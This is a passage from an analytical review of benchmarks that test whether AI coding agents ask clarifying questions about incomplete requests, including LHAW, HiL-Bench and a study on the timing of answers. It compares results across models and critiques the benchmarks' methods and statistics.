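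The simulated user is also unusually helpful. It answers immediately, stays responsive however many questions it has already received, and has access to the developers' later comments on the issue and the list of files they changed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues limit the number of exchanges to reduce this advantage, but a short conversation with a fully informed user is still easier than one with someone who only partly remembers the problem. The measured gains are probably closer to an upper limit than to what an agent would gain in ordinary use.

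None of the models tested is current. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two from 2025, did far better than most of the older ones, and newer models may score above its 89%. The study also doesn't show that every current model asks as rarely as Qwen 3 Coder did. Still, GPT-5.5 missed most of the less obvious gaps in ClarifyCodeBench, so better models haven't eliminated the problem.

### A second agent that watches for gaps

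An agent that is editing code may not check whether it has enough information. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) therefore gives that job to a second agent. The main agent explores the repository and edits the code, while the second reads the record of that work and looks for signs of missing information. Edwards and Schuster built this scaffold on OpenHands and tested it on shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified.

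With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents together resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that also decided for itself when to ask. A revision in June 2026 added the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, as *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's Codex, reports:

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened issue, no questions | 54.8% | – |
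| Shortened issue, one agent | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Shortened issue, separate agent for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Original issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the separate agent recovered 14.6 of the 15.6 percentage points lost by shortening the issues, or 94%. The single agent recovered 41%. The first version of *Ask or Assume?* reported that 70.8% of the original issues were resolved, which would make the separate agent's recovery 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 54.8% of the shortened issues without asking anything, which makes the higher of the two conflicting figures for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, more plausible.

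That 54.8% is a problem for the detection test in Ambig-SWE. Vijayvargiya and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write summaries that no agent could solve, and they define underspecification as missing information that would prevent an expert from succeeding. But an agent with no one to ask solved more than half of the tasks. By their own definition, many of the shortened issues may not be underspecified, and an agent that asks no questions about those is not obviously making a mistake.

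The percentages in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* allow a closer look. The two-agent system asked questions about 344 of the 500 tasks:

| Tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Number | Solved by the two-agent system | Solved without any interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asked at least one question | 344 | 227 (66%) | 153 (44%) |
| It did not ask | 156 | 120 (77%) | 121 (78%) |

The two-agent system lost essentially no successes by not asking questions on the 156 tasks, so it was good at recognising tasks it could solve alone. Asking about the other 344 brought 74 more successes. The agent without a user had solved 153 of those 344 tasks, although the two-agent system could not have known this in advance.

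An agent might solve an issue with missing details because the code supplies them, because it remembers the project, or because it guesses well. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe a task about two-digit years in web dates, where the existing code used a fixed cutoff of 70. Qwen 3 Coder recalled internet standards and common practice, decided that the cutoff was the problem, and wrote a fix that passed. The relevant standard is public, so it is hard to fault the agent for not asking.

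Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% of the tasks, but it asked more than three times as many questions in total as Claude Sonnet 4.5. It asked questions on 87% of the tasks, averaging 8.71 on those, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.06 on the tasks where it asked.

The systems also differed in when they asked. An interactive baseline asked 97.6% of its questions early. The two-agent system with Claude asked 41.8% of its questions early and 43.4% in the middle, while the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late, when it may already have written much of the code. Ambig-SWE's three-turn limit would miss many of the two-agent system's questions, even though that system solved the most tasks.

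All of these tasks had shortened issues, so the results don't show how often the second agent would interrupt a user whose request was complete. If only 10% of requests were incomplete, and the agent asked about even 10% of the complete ones, most of its interruptions would be unnecessary.

The advantage also shrinks when the gaps are less obvious. Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with other methods on ClarifyCodeBench, including one from *Ask or Assume?* in which a second model reviews the decision to ask. This method covered slightly more of the planted gaps than letting one model decide alone, but a smaller share of its questions concerned a gap. The reviewing model has less information on this benchmark because short programming problems have no repository and produce no long record of searches and failed attempts.

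### Training a model to ask useful questions

To improve the questions, *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model to write them, rewarding questions that are relevant to the task and that a user could answer. The resulting model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters, small enough to run alongside a larger coding model. On underspecified software tasks, it matched GPT-5's resolve rate while asking 41% fewer questions.

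The two parts of the reward address different faults seen in Ambig-SWE. Someone who reports a bug might well know a workaround, but it would rarely help an agent fix the class. Details of the current implementation would help, but that person may never have seen them. A question can also meet both criteria and still waste the user's time, as when Haiku asked where a class was located instead of searching for it. To discourage such questions, the training would also have to account for what the agent can find in the repository.

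Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask, using HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 score as the reward.

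## LHAW: which missing details matter and when the answer must arrive

The summaries in Ambig-SWE left out so much at once that nobody could tell which missing detail caused a failure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of the tasks without the missing details. Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, addressed both problems in LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), released in February 2026. Pu and colleagues remove one or two details at a time, then run agents on the shortened instructions to see whether the missing details matter. In May 2026, researchers at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) used the resulting tasks to test how late an answer can arrive and still help.

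### Removing one detail at a time

LHAW starts from tasks that agents can already make progress on, so a failure on the shortened version probably comes from the missing information. Besides SWE-bench Pro, it uses MCP-Atlas, which tests whether agents call the right tools on connected services, and TheAgentCompany, which has them do office work such as payroll in a simulated software company. From the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, Pu and colleagues kept the 417 with at least three tests of the new behaviour, and then the 100 that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once. This selection probably also excludes many tasks whose tests demand unstated details.

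Gemini 3 Flash reads each complete request and picks out short pieces of information that an agent needs. It gives each piece one of four labels:

| Label | What the piece tells the agent | In a complete version of the invoice request |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce and what counts as done | A CSV file |
| Constraint | Rules, limits and methods | Leave out invoices below 50 euros |
| Input | Where to find data, files or tools | The invoices table in the billing database |
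| Context | Background and the meaning of terms | "Overdue" means 14 days late |

The model also scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. *Criticality* is how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and *guessability* is how easily an agent could recover the right one. The best candidates for removal have the highest priority:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The 50-euro minimum would score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong figure spoils the export and an agent couldn't find the right one in the repository. The 14-day rule would score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because an agent could discover it in the mailer. If the owner needed a CSV file, that detail would also score 0.5. Yet the existing exports settle the format, while the code is inconsistent about what "overdue" means. The score is a model's rough estimate, so Pu and colleagues use it only to choose candidates.

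LHAW tests three ways of removing a detail from a task: deleting it, replacing it with a vague phrase, or replacing it with a generic one. One spreadsheet task asks for sky-blue headers (#87CEEB) and horizontally centred values. Deleting these details leaves "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is odd enough to make an attentive reader stop. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", and the generic one for "an appropriate color". On about 230 candidates from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash's pass@3 was 29.6% after deletion, 27.5% with generic wording and 19.2% with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents may notice missing text but make a confident wrong assumption when the wording is vague. The released benchmark uses only deletion, so its gaps may be easier to notice than those in requests that mention "the file" or "the usual format".

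### Classifying a gap by its outcome

Next, an agent attempts each shortened request several times, three in the released benchmark. Pu and colleagues record the end state of each run, meaning the list of checkpoints it passed and failed. For coding tasks, the checkpoints are the tests of the new behaviour. The written definitions then sort the variants into four classes:

| Class | Successful runs | End states |
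|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None | Any |
| Divergent | At least one | Different |
| Benign | At least one | All the same |
| New task | None | All the same |

A benign variant therefore succeeds every time. In a new-task variant, the deletion leaves a different but complete request, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". Deleting the whole sentence about the collection minimum would do the same to the invoice request. The agent would export every overdue invoice, and no reader could tell that there had been a minimum. The agent would have no reason to ask, so LHAW discards these variants.

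As the definitions are written, every new-task variant also counts as outcome-critical, because both classes require only failures. The code that Pu and colleagues released avoids this overlap by requiring different end states for outcome-critical variants. It also requires a language model to judge that a new-task variant has become a different task. But a variant then fits no class if every run fails with the same end state and the judge considers the task unchanged.

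That case matters because models tend to repeat one interpretation of an incomplete request. If every run took "overdue" to mean one day late, all of them would fail the same tests, and the judge might classify them as having completed the request as written. LHAW would then discard the kind of silent guess that is hardest to detect by repeating runs. The judge's instructions to reject any answer that relies on an assumption beyond the request should prevent this if it detects the assumption. The new-task class removed only 18 of the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany.

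Three runs is also a small sample. An agent that solves a shortened task 30% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing all three runs, which would make the task look outcome-critical. An agent that solves it 80% of the time has a 51% chance (0.8³) of succeeding in all three, which would make the missing detail look benign.

The final benchmark has 285 variants: 100 from SWE-bench Pro, 100 from MCP-Atlas and 85 from TheAgentCompany. Of the 100 coding variants, 31 are outcome-critical, but Pu and colleagues chose the mix of classes, so this share doesn't show how common such gaps are in ordinary requests.

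### What agents recover by asking

In the main experiment, Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the complete request and which parts were missing. They also warned agents in the prompt that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it. The agents therefore had to work out what was missing, but they didn't have to suspect on their own that something was.

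On MCP-Atlas, 38 variants lack one detail and 62 lack two. The table gives pass@3 in percent:

| Model | Complete request | One missing | One missing, with user | Two missing | Two missing, with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
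| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

Removing a second detail lowered the average from about 51% to 39%, but when agents could ask a user, the two groups were almost equal, at 71% and 73%. In ClarifyCodeBench, models rarely addressed both gaps when a task had two. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent in LHAW can raise several points in one message and get several answers back.

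The losses are somewhat exaggerated because Pu and colleagues selected only tasks that Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had all solved. That selection sets the three models' score on the complete requests at 100%, but they would probably fail some of them if they tried again.

The same problem affects the most striking coding result. GPT-5.2 solved 69% of the SWE-bench Pro variants without a user to ask and 91% with one, compared with 88% of the complete originals. Without a user, it solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all 69 of the others, which suggests that the classes were based on GPT-5.2's own runs. If so, a variant counted as outcome-critical only if GPT-5.2 had failed it, and the model would probably have solved a few of the 31 on a second try, even without a user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of those variants without asking, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 39%, so many of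 the missing details were critical only for some models. GPT-5.2's gain from 0% to 71% on the outcome-critical variants is still too large to explain convincingly by luck, but the true benefit of the answers is probably smaller than 71 percentage points.

The other models gained little on code because they hardly asked. Sonnet asked in 11% of runs, and its overall score stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, despite the note in the prompt.

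Which missing details do the most harm depends on the type of task. On the coding variants, models with no user to ask solved 57% to 64% of variants with a missing goal, but 78% to 91% of those with a missing input. An agent can search a repository for a file, but the code may not show what the user wants done. On MCP-Atlas, missing inputs were among the most harmful gaps, and models solved only 35% to 49% of those variants. Missing context did the least harm there, with success rates of 75% to 92%, though only 12 variants lacked context.

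### Gain per question

Some agents recover more by asking much more often. To compare them, Pu and colleagues divide the gain by the number of questions:

gain per question = (pass@3 with a user − pass@3 without) ÷ all questions asked

The gain is in percentage points. Over 300 MCP-Atlas runs, Sonnet asked 186 questions and gained 32 points, or 0.17 per question.

| Model on MCP-Atlas | Without user | With user | Questions | Gain per question |
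|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 186 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | about 160 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | about 210 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | about 140 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | about 480 | 0.07 |

The approximate totals are the number of runs with questions multiplied by the average number of questions per run. GPT-5.2 asked about 300 more questions than Sonnet for the same gain, so a user might reasonably prefer Sonnet. On the coding variants, however, GPT-5.2's figure was 0.08 and Sonnet's was zero. GPT-5.2 did better there mainly because it asked more readily.

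A model can look efficient on this measure because it asks very few questions. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest figure in the study, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, but its gain of 4.8 points amounts to about four of the 85 variants. The scale is also arbitrary because it depends on the number of attempts. If Pu and colleagues had run six attempts per variant and estimated pass@3 from them, the number of questions would have roughly doubled and every figure would have roughly halved, with no change in how the agents behaved.

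A further test shows what additional questions are worth. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet that the user was a busy executive, a colleague working on other tasks, or a supervisor sitting in a live session and waiting to answer. The gains here are in the average share of checkpoints passed:

| User described in the prompt | Questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
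| Colleague | 241 | 23.8 |
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 |

Moving from the executive to no description added 62 questions and 6.6 points, or about 0.11 points per question. Moving from no description to the supervisor added another 80 questions and 2.3 points, or 0.03 points per question. An average gain per question hides this decline. Sonnet also distributed its questions sensibly, averaging 0.99 per run on outcome-critical variants with the supervisor and 0.22 on benign ones with the executive.

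Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the questions. It found poor question quality in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions, mainly because GPT-5.2 combined several questions in one message. ClarEval treats this habit as efficient because it saves the user a turn. The language model also found that GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the same runs, which is a more serious fault. Instructions to plan or reflect made no clear difference to the results. On TheAgentCompany, with a user available, GPT-5.2 scored between 37% and 40% across four styles of prompt, and it scored lowest with the style that led it to ask most often.

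### Rules that nobody stated

An agent may never notice a missing rule, whereas a missing goal can stop it. In October 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues measured this difference in *AM-Bench* by scoring separately whether an agent finished the work and whether it kept to the user's rules. They made six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks and ran five models in four scaffolds, for 20,160 runs in all. They use "constraints" to mean limits on what the agent may do, such as which data it may open, and their "context" includes what LHAW calls "input".

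| What the request lacks | Finished the work | Kept the rules | Did both | Estimated gain from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Agents finished just as often without the constraint, but every finished run broke a rule. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the gain from answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete task. The estimate is so low for constraints because agents rarely asked about them, since a missing constraint didn't block their work.

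An agent isn't always at fault for breaking a rule it never saw. Some of these versions resemble LHAW's new tasks, because the request still looks complete without the rule. If the owner in the invoice request had left out the ban on changing stored data, for example, an agent would probably have marked the invoices without asking. But where the action is itself risky, such as opening protected data, a careful agent would have reason to ask anyway.

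### Inserting the answer partway through

In LHAW, agents decide when to ask, so a late question may simply come from an agent that was already struggling. In the PwC study, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed that choice by barring questions and supplying the missing detail in a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They used 84 LHAW variants: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-bench Pro.

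The researchers measured how many actions each model took on average with the complete request, then sent the message after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number. Each model also attempted the task with the complete request, and with the incomplete request and no answer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 84 variants, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas. With three attempts per condition, the experiment took 6,048 runs.

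Gulati and colleagues expected the timing to matter because agents commit themselves as they work. They write C(t) for the share of the actions up to time t that depend on the missing detail, and propose a limit:

value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

If 6 of the first 10 actions depend on a missing date range, an answer after the tenth is worth at most 40% as much as one given at the start. This limit assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, which is true of an email it has sent but not of code it can rewrite. The limit also fails when every action depends on the missing goal. C(t) is then 1 from the first action, which implies that an answer after even one step out of a hundred is worthless. The formula is therefore useful for explaining the general idea, but the value of a late answer still has to be measured.

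The table gives average pass@3 over pairs of a model and a variant:

| Benchmark and missing detail | No answer | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
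| MCP-Atlas, context | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SWE-bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| SWE-bench Pro, context | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal recovered nearly all the lost performance. When the answer came 30% of the way through the run, about three-quarters of that benefit was gone, and at 70% all of it was. In one task, the user wanted CSV but had not said so, and the models began to produce JSON instead. When the answer came at the halfway point, two of three models threw away three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

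Answers about inputs helped less at first, but their benefit shrank more slowly with delay. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and look, so it doesn't depend entirely on the user. The constraint row for MCP-Atlas can't show the effect of timing, because the models did no better with the complete request than without an answer.

That row is a reason to doubt the experiment as a whole. Pu and colleagues had chosen MCP-Atlas tasks that their reference models could solve, and all five of their models passed at least 87% of them with the complete request. In the PwC runs, the success rate with the complete request was only 12% on the constraint tasks and averaged about 50% across the four MCP-Atlas rows. DeepSeek may explain part of the shortfall, but a gap this wide suggests a difference in the set-up or the grading. Some of the inserted messages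 were also hard to understand, such as one that combined two missing details and ended with "Also, 0.50."

The MCP-Atlas runs lasted only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% message arrived after the first or second action. In a six-action task, the 10% and 30% messages both arrived after the first action. The result supports settling the goal before starting work, but it can't show that an agent on a 200-step task has exactly 20 steps to settle it.

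### Whether late answers do harm

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports results for 22 combinations of missing detail and late timing (70% or 90% of the way through the run) across its three benchmarks. The late answer beat no answer in 12 of them, tied in four and did worse in six. These results do not support the abstract's claim that putting off any type of clarification past the middle of the run is worse than never asking.

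The worst case with a reasonable sample is missing input information on MCP-Atlas, where agents scored 0.25 when the answer arrived 90% of the way through and 0.33 when they got no answer. With 28 pairs in the average, that difference amounts to about two pairs. For missing goals, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.39 with the late answer and 0.40 without it. Late messages may still confuse an agent in some tasks. When agents learned halfway through one budget report that all figures should be in thousands, they sometimes introduced errors while converting what they had already written.

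On SWE-bench Pro, answers about goals, inputs and constraints beat no answer at all 15 timings. Even at 90% of the run, the constraint answer gave 0.68, against 0.56 with no answer. This contradicts the abstract, though Gulati and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that constraint answers stayed above the no-answer level on SWE-bench Pro. Code is easier to correct than most tool calls, since an agent that learns late that "overdue" means 14 days can change one line and rerun its tests.

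The coding evidence is thin, however. It comes from 18 variants and three models, which can form only 54 pairs, yet the four rows add up to 88. Some pairs must count in more than one row, or the rows include other variants, although according to the paper each pair counts once. The 0.12 difference for constraints is about four of 31 pairs and could be chance. In the context row, the models did worse with the complete request than with no answer, so the noise is large. Some coding runs with the complete request took only one action, so for those tasks all five messages arrived after the first action and the "90%" answer was actually early.

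LHAW found a statistically significant benefit from answers only for outcome-critical gaps in goals and constraints, and only when the answer arrived by 30% of the way through the run. The samples were small, so the lack of a significant result at 70% or 90% doesn't mean that the answer had stopped helping.

Agents did waste more work when the answer came late. On SWE-bench Pro, when the answer came at the 10% mark, agents had taken an average of 0.7 actions that never appear in the runs with complete requests. At the 90% mark, the average was 10.4. On TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from zero to 21.7%. Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits on wasted work, because an agent may learn something useful while looking in the wrong place.

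Other studies suggest that late information helps but is hard for agents to incorporate. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts agents during web tasks to change the request. Agents that received an added requirement midway did better against the final request than agents that never received it. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented newly disclosed behaviour at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases, but 11.4% of the requirements that had already worked failed a later check. *SWE-Clar* found that GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49% of its tasks when it finished asking before coding, and 26% when it could also ask while coding.

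### When models choose the moment themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which the models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each did 100, on incomplete versions of seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. The prompt told them that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Questions in total | Average position of the first question | Successful sessions |
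|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | – | – |

GPT-5.2 asked no questions in 48% of sessions, even though every session had something missing, yet LHAW labels it an "over-clarifier". Sonnet succeeded more often with far fewer questions. LHAW suggests that Sonnet may have asked better questions, but Sonnet may also be better at the tasks themselves.

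They conclude that no model asks within the best window for any type of detail. For goals, a first question at 43% or 50% of the run is late by the MCP-Atlas results. But their results put the window for questions about inputs at about the first half of the run, and GPT-5.2's average falls inside it. The windows also come mainly from MCP-Atlas, while the sessions used TheAgentCompany. On that benchmark, answers about goals made no visible difference whenever they arrived (0.08 to 0.12, against 0.12 with no answer), so there is no good evidence that asking earlier would have helped in these sessions.

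An agent may also have a good reason not to ask in its first few steps. Some gaps become visible only when it reads the code, and the two-agent system in *Ask or Assume?* did well while asking many of its questions midway through the task.

A model's asking rate can also vary between studies. Pu and colleagues used the same prompt wording and benchmark as the PwC sessions, and reported that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. In the PwC sessions, which used only seven of the tasks and may have used a different scaffold, the rates were 52%, 23% and zero.

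## HiL-Bench: asking about gaps found midway through a task

HiL-Bench, which Scale AI released in April 2026, tests whether agents ask about gaps that turn up midway through a task, when the code or data doesn't settle a point the requester took for granted. Many gaps in ordinary projects turn up this way. LHAW, by contrast, removes details from the request itself, so a careful reader could suspect some of the gaps before starting work. For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues took 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent answers a question by writing a database query. They planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all, and call them *blockers* because an agent should have to resolve every one to pass.

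### Planting the blockers

Trained annotators wrote the blockers by hand. They rewrote the task statements and, where necessary, changed the code, the database or the notes that define business terms for the agent. They were not allowed to leave obvious markers such as "TODO". The team also erased each repository's commit history so an agent couldn't look up the answer there.

| Type | Software | Queries | Total | Example |
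|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 205 | 271 | 476 (42%) | A question asks about "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is |
| Ambiguous request | 161 | 247 | 408 (36%) | Code must handle one part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it, normalising it or leaving it to another component |
| Contradictory information | 167 | 80 | 247 (22%) | One requirement says to show only the strongest match for each security flaw, and another says to keep every match |

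The types overlap. One of the published "ambiguous" examples is closer to a contradiction, since two of its requirements are that changes to a default country must update the display and that most such changes should be ignored once the page has loaded.

Another example is a task statement that omits the wording and version number of a deprecation warning. The same omission made scikit-learn issue 14520 nearly impossible in SWE-bench. HiL-Bench makes this a fairer test because the agent can ask for the wording, though it still has to realise that the wording matters.

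Every blocker had to meet seven criteria:

- *Realism*: it could plausibly occur in ordinary engineering or data analysis.
- *Criticality*: a solution that ignores it is wrong, not just unpolished.
- *Objectivity*: it has one resolution, which gives an exact value or behaviour.
- *Vast search space*: an agent can't find the resolution by guessing or by trying out possibilities. This rules out common defaults such as three retries.
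- *Independence*: resolving one blocker doesn't reveal the answer to another.
- *No contamination*: nothing that the agent can read contains the resolution.
- *Non-contrived*: it grows out of the existing task, so a reasonable engineer might think of it.

The collection minimum in the invoice request would qualify, but the file format would not. "Overdue" is a doubtful case because it has only two likely meanings.

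Each task went through five or six rounds of human review and two automated checks. Reference models had to pass no more than 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, and at least one model had to pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers at the start.

### What an agent can't see at the start

To check that the gaps emerge during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases or the business notes. It could still ask questions, but its recall fell from 61% to 11%. With about four blockers per task, it resolved about 0.4 per task instead of 2.4. Recall fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the database question itself.

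Access to the environment probably helps agents both notice gaps and ask specific questions about them. For example, one database has seven similar rating columns, with no indication of which is the "overall" rating. An agent that hasn't seen the columns has no reason to suspect a problem. If it does ask what "overall" means, HiL-Bench's answering tool may reject the question as too broad. The drop to 11% therefore reflects difficulty with both noticing the gap and phrasing the question. The check used only one model and only the database tasks, so it is weaker evidence about the software tasks.

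Still, this result qualifies the PwC study's advice to settle goals before starting work, because an agent can't ask at the start about a conflict it will discover only when it reads the tables.

### Ask-F1 and the answering tool

The agent asks its questions through a tool called `ask_human`. The tool uses the language model Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with a registry that lists every blocker, its resolution and several ways of asking about it. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the resolution. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant question".

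Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall of these questions:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In Trinh and colleagues' example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers. It resolves four of the blockers, so recall is 80%, but only four of its questions are relevant, so precision is 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with eight questions, precision would have been 50% and Ask-F1 61.5%.

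The formula allows an agent to raise its precision by repeating a question that has already resolved a blocker, but the models tested didn't do this. On software tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task with 26.3% precision, or 1.24 relevant questions. It resolved 34.6% of an average of 3.55 blockers per task, or 1.23, so almost every relevant question resolved a new blocker.

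On a human-labelled sample, the tool's verdicts had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected about one valid question in eleven. Trinh and colleagues say they set the higher target for precision because rejecting valid questions would undermine the benchmark, but such rejections lower recall, not precision. An agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers would get all four answers only 69% of the time (0.91⁴), unless it rephrased the rejected questions. The tool answers those with "irrelevant question", which gives the agent little reason to try again.

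### The results

The table gives results for the four models in the main experiment, all run in the SWE-agent scaffold. "Complete" is pass@3 when the agent receives all the resolutions in advance, and "asking" is pass@3 when it has to ask for them.

| Tasks and model | Complete | Asking | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
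| Queries: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Queries: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Queries: GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Software: GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
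| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |

The running text of Trinh and colleagues gives slightly different figures for the best model, 38% on queries and 12% on software.

The two GPT models asked few questions, but more than half were relevant. Gemini found nearly as many blockers as Claude on the query tasks, but asked roughly two more questions per task. On the software tasks, Claude asked the most questions of the four models and had the lowest precision.

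Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models have the skill to do the work and lack only the judgement to ask. This is convincing for the queries. On software, three of the four models failed about three tasks in ten even when given all the missing information, perhaps in some cases because of flaws already in SWE-bench Pro. These failures can't explain a fall from 69% to 9%, but they do mean that better questions alone wouldn't bring these models close to 100%.

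### Four answers out of four

Agents can have pass rates this low without being hopeless at asking. Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent has a 35% chance of resolving each, roughly the recall of Claude and Gemini on software. It resolves all four in 0.35⁴, or 1.5%, of runs. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.015)³, or 4.4%.

This calculation assumes that all blockers are equally easy to find, that finding one makes the agent neither more nor less likely to find another, and that the three attempts are independent. It also assumes that an agent never guesses a resolution correctly and never fails once it has all the answers. The prediction is often surprisingly close:

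| Tasks and model | Recall | Predicted pass@3 | Actual pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries: Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| Queries: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 32.5% | 35.3% |
| Queries: GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 0.8% | 17.3% |
| Queries: GPT-5.3 Codex | 14.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Software: GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
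| Software: GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

GPT-5.4's result on the queries is the main exception. It probably asked about every blocker in some tasks and about none in many others, which gives more passes than the same number of answers spread evenly across tasks. A few of its passes may also be lucky guesses, since the selection rule allowed a pass rate of up to 5% without any questions. GPT-5.3 Codex's pass rate of 5.3% is not far above that limit.

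Under the same assumptions, an agent with 60% recall would have a pass@3 of 34%, and one with 80% recall would have 79%. A moderate improvement in asking can therefore more than double the score. The rule is harsh but not unreasonable, because one invented figure would spoil the invoice export.

### Failure patterns by model family

Trinh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and they describe a different pattern for each family.

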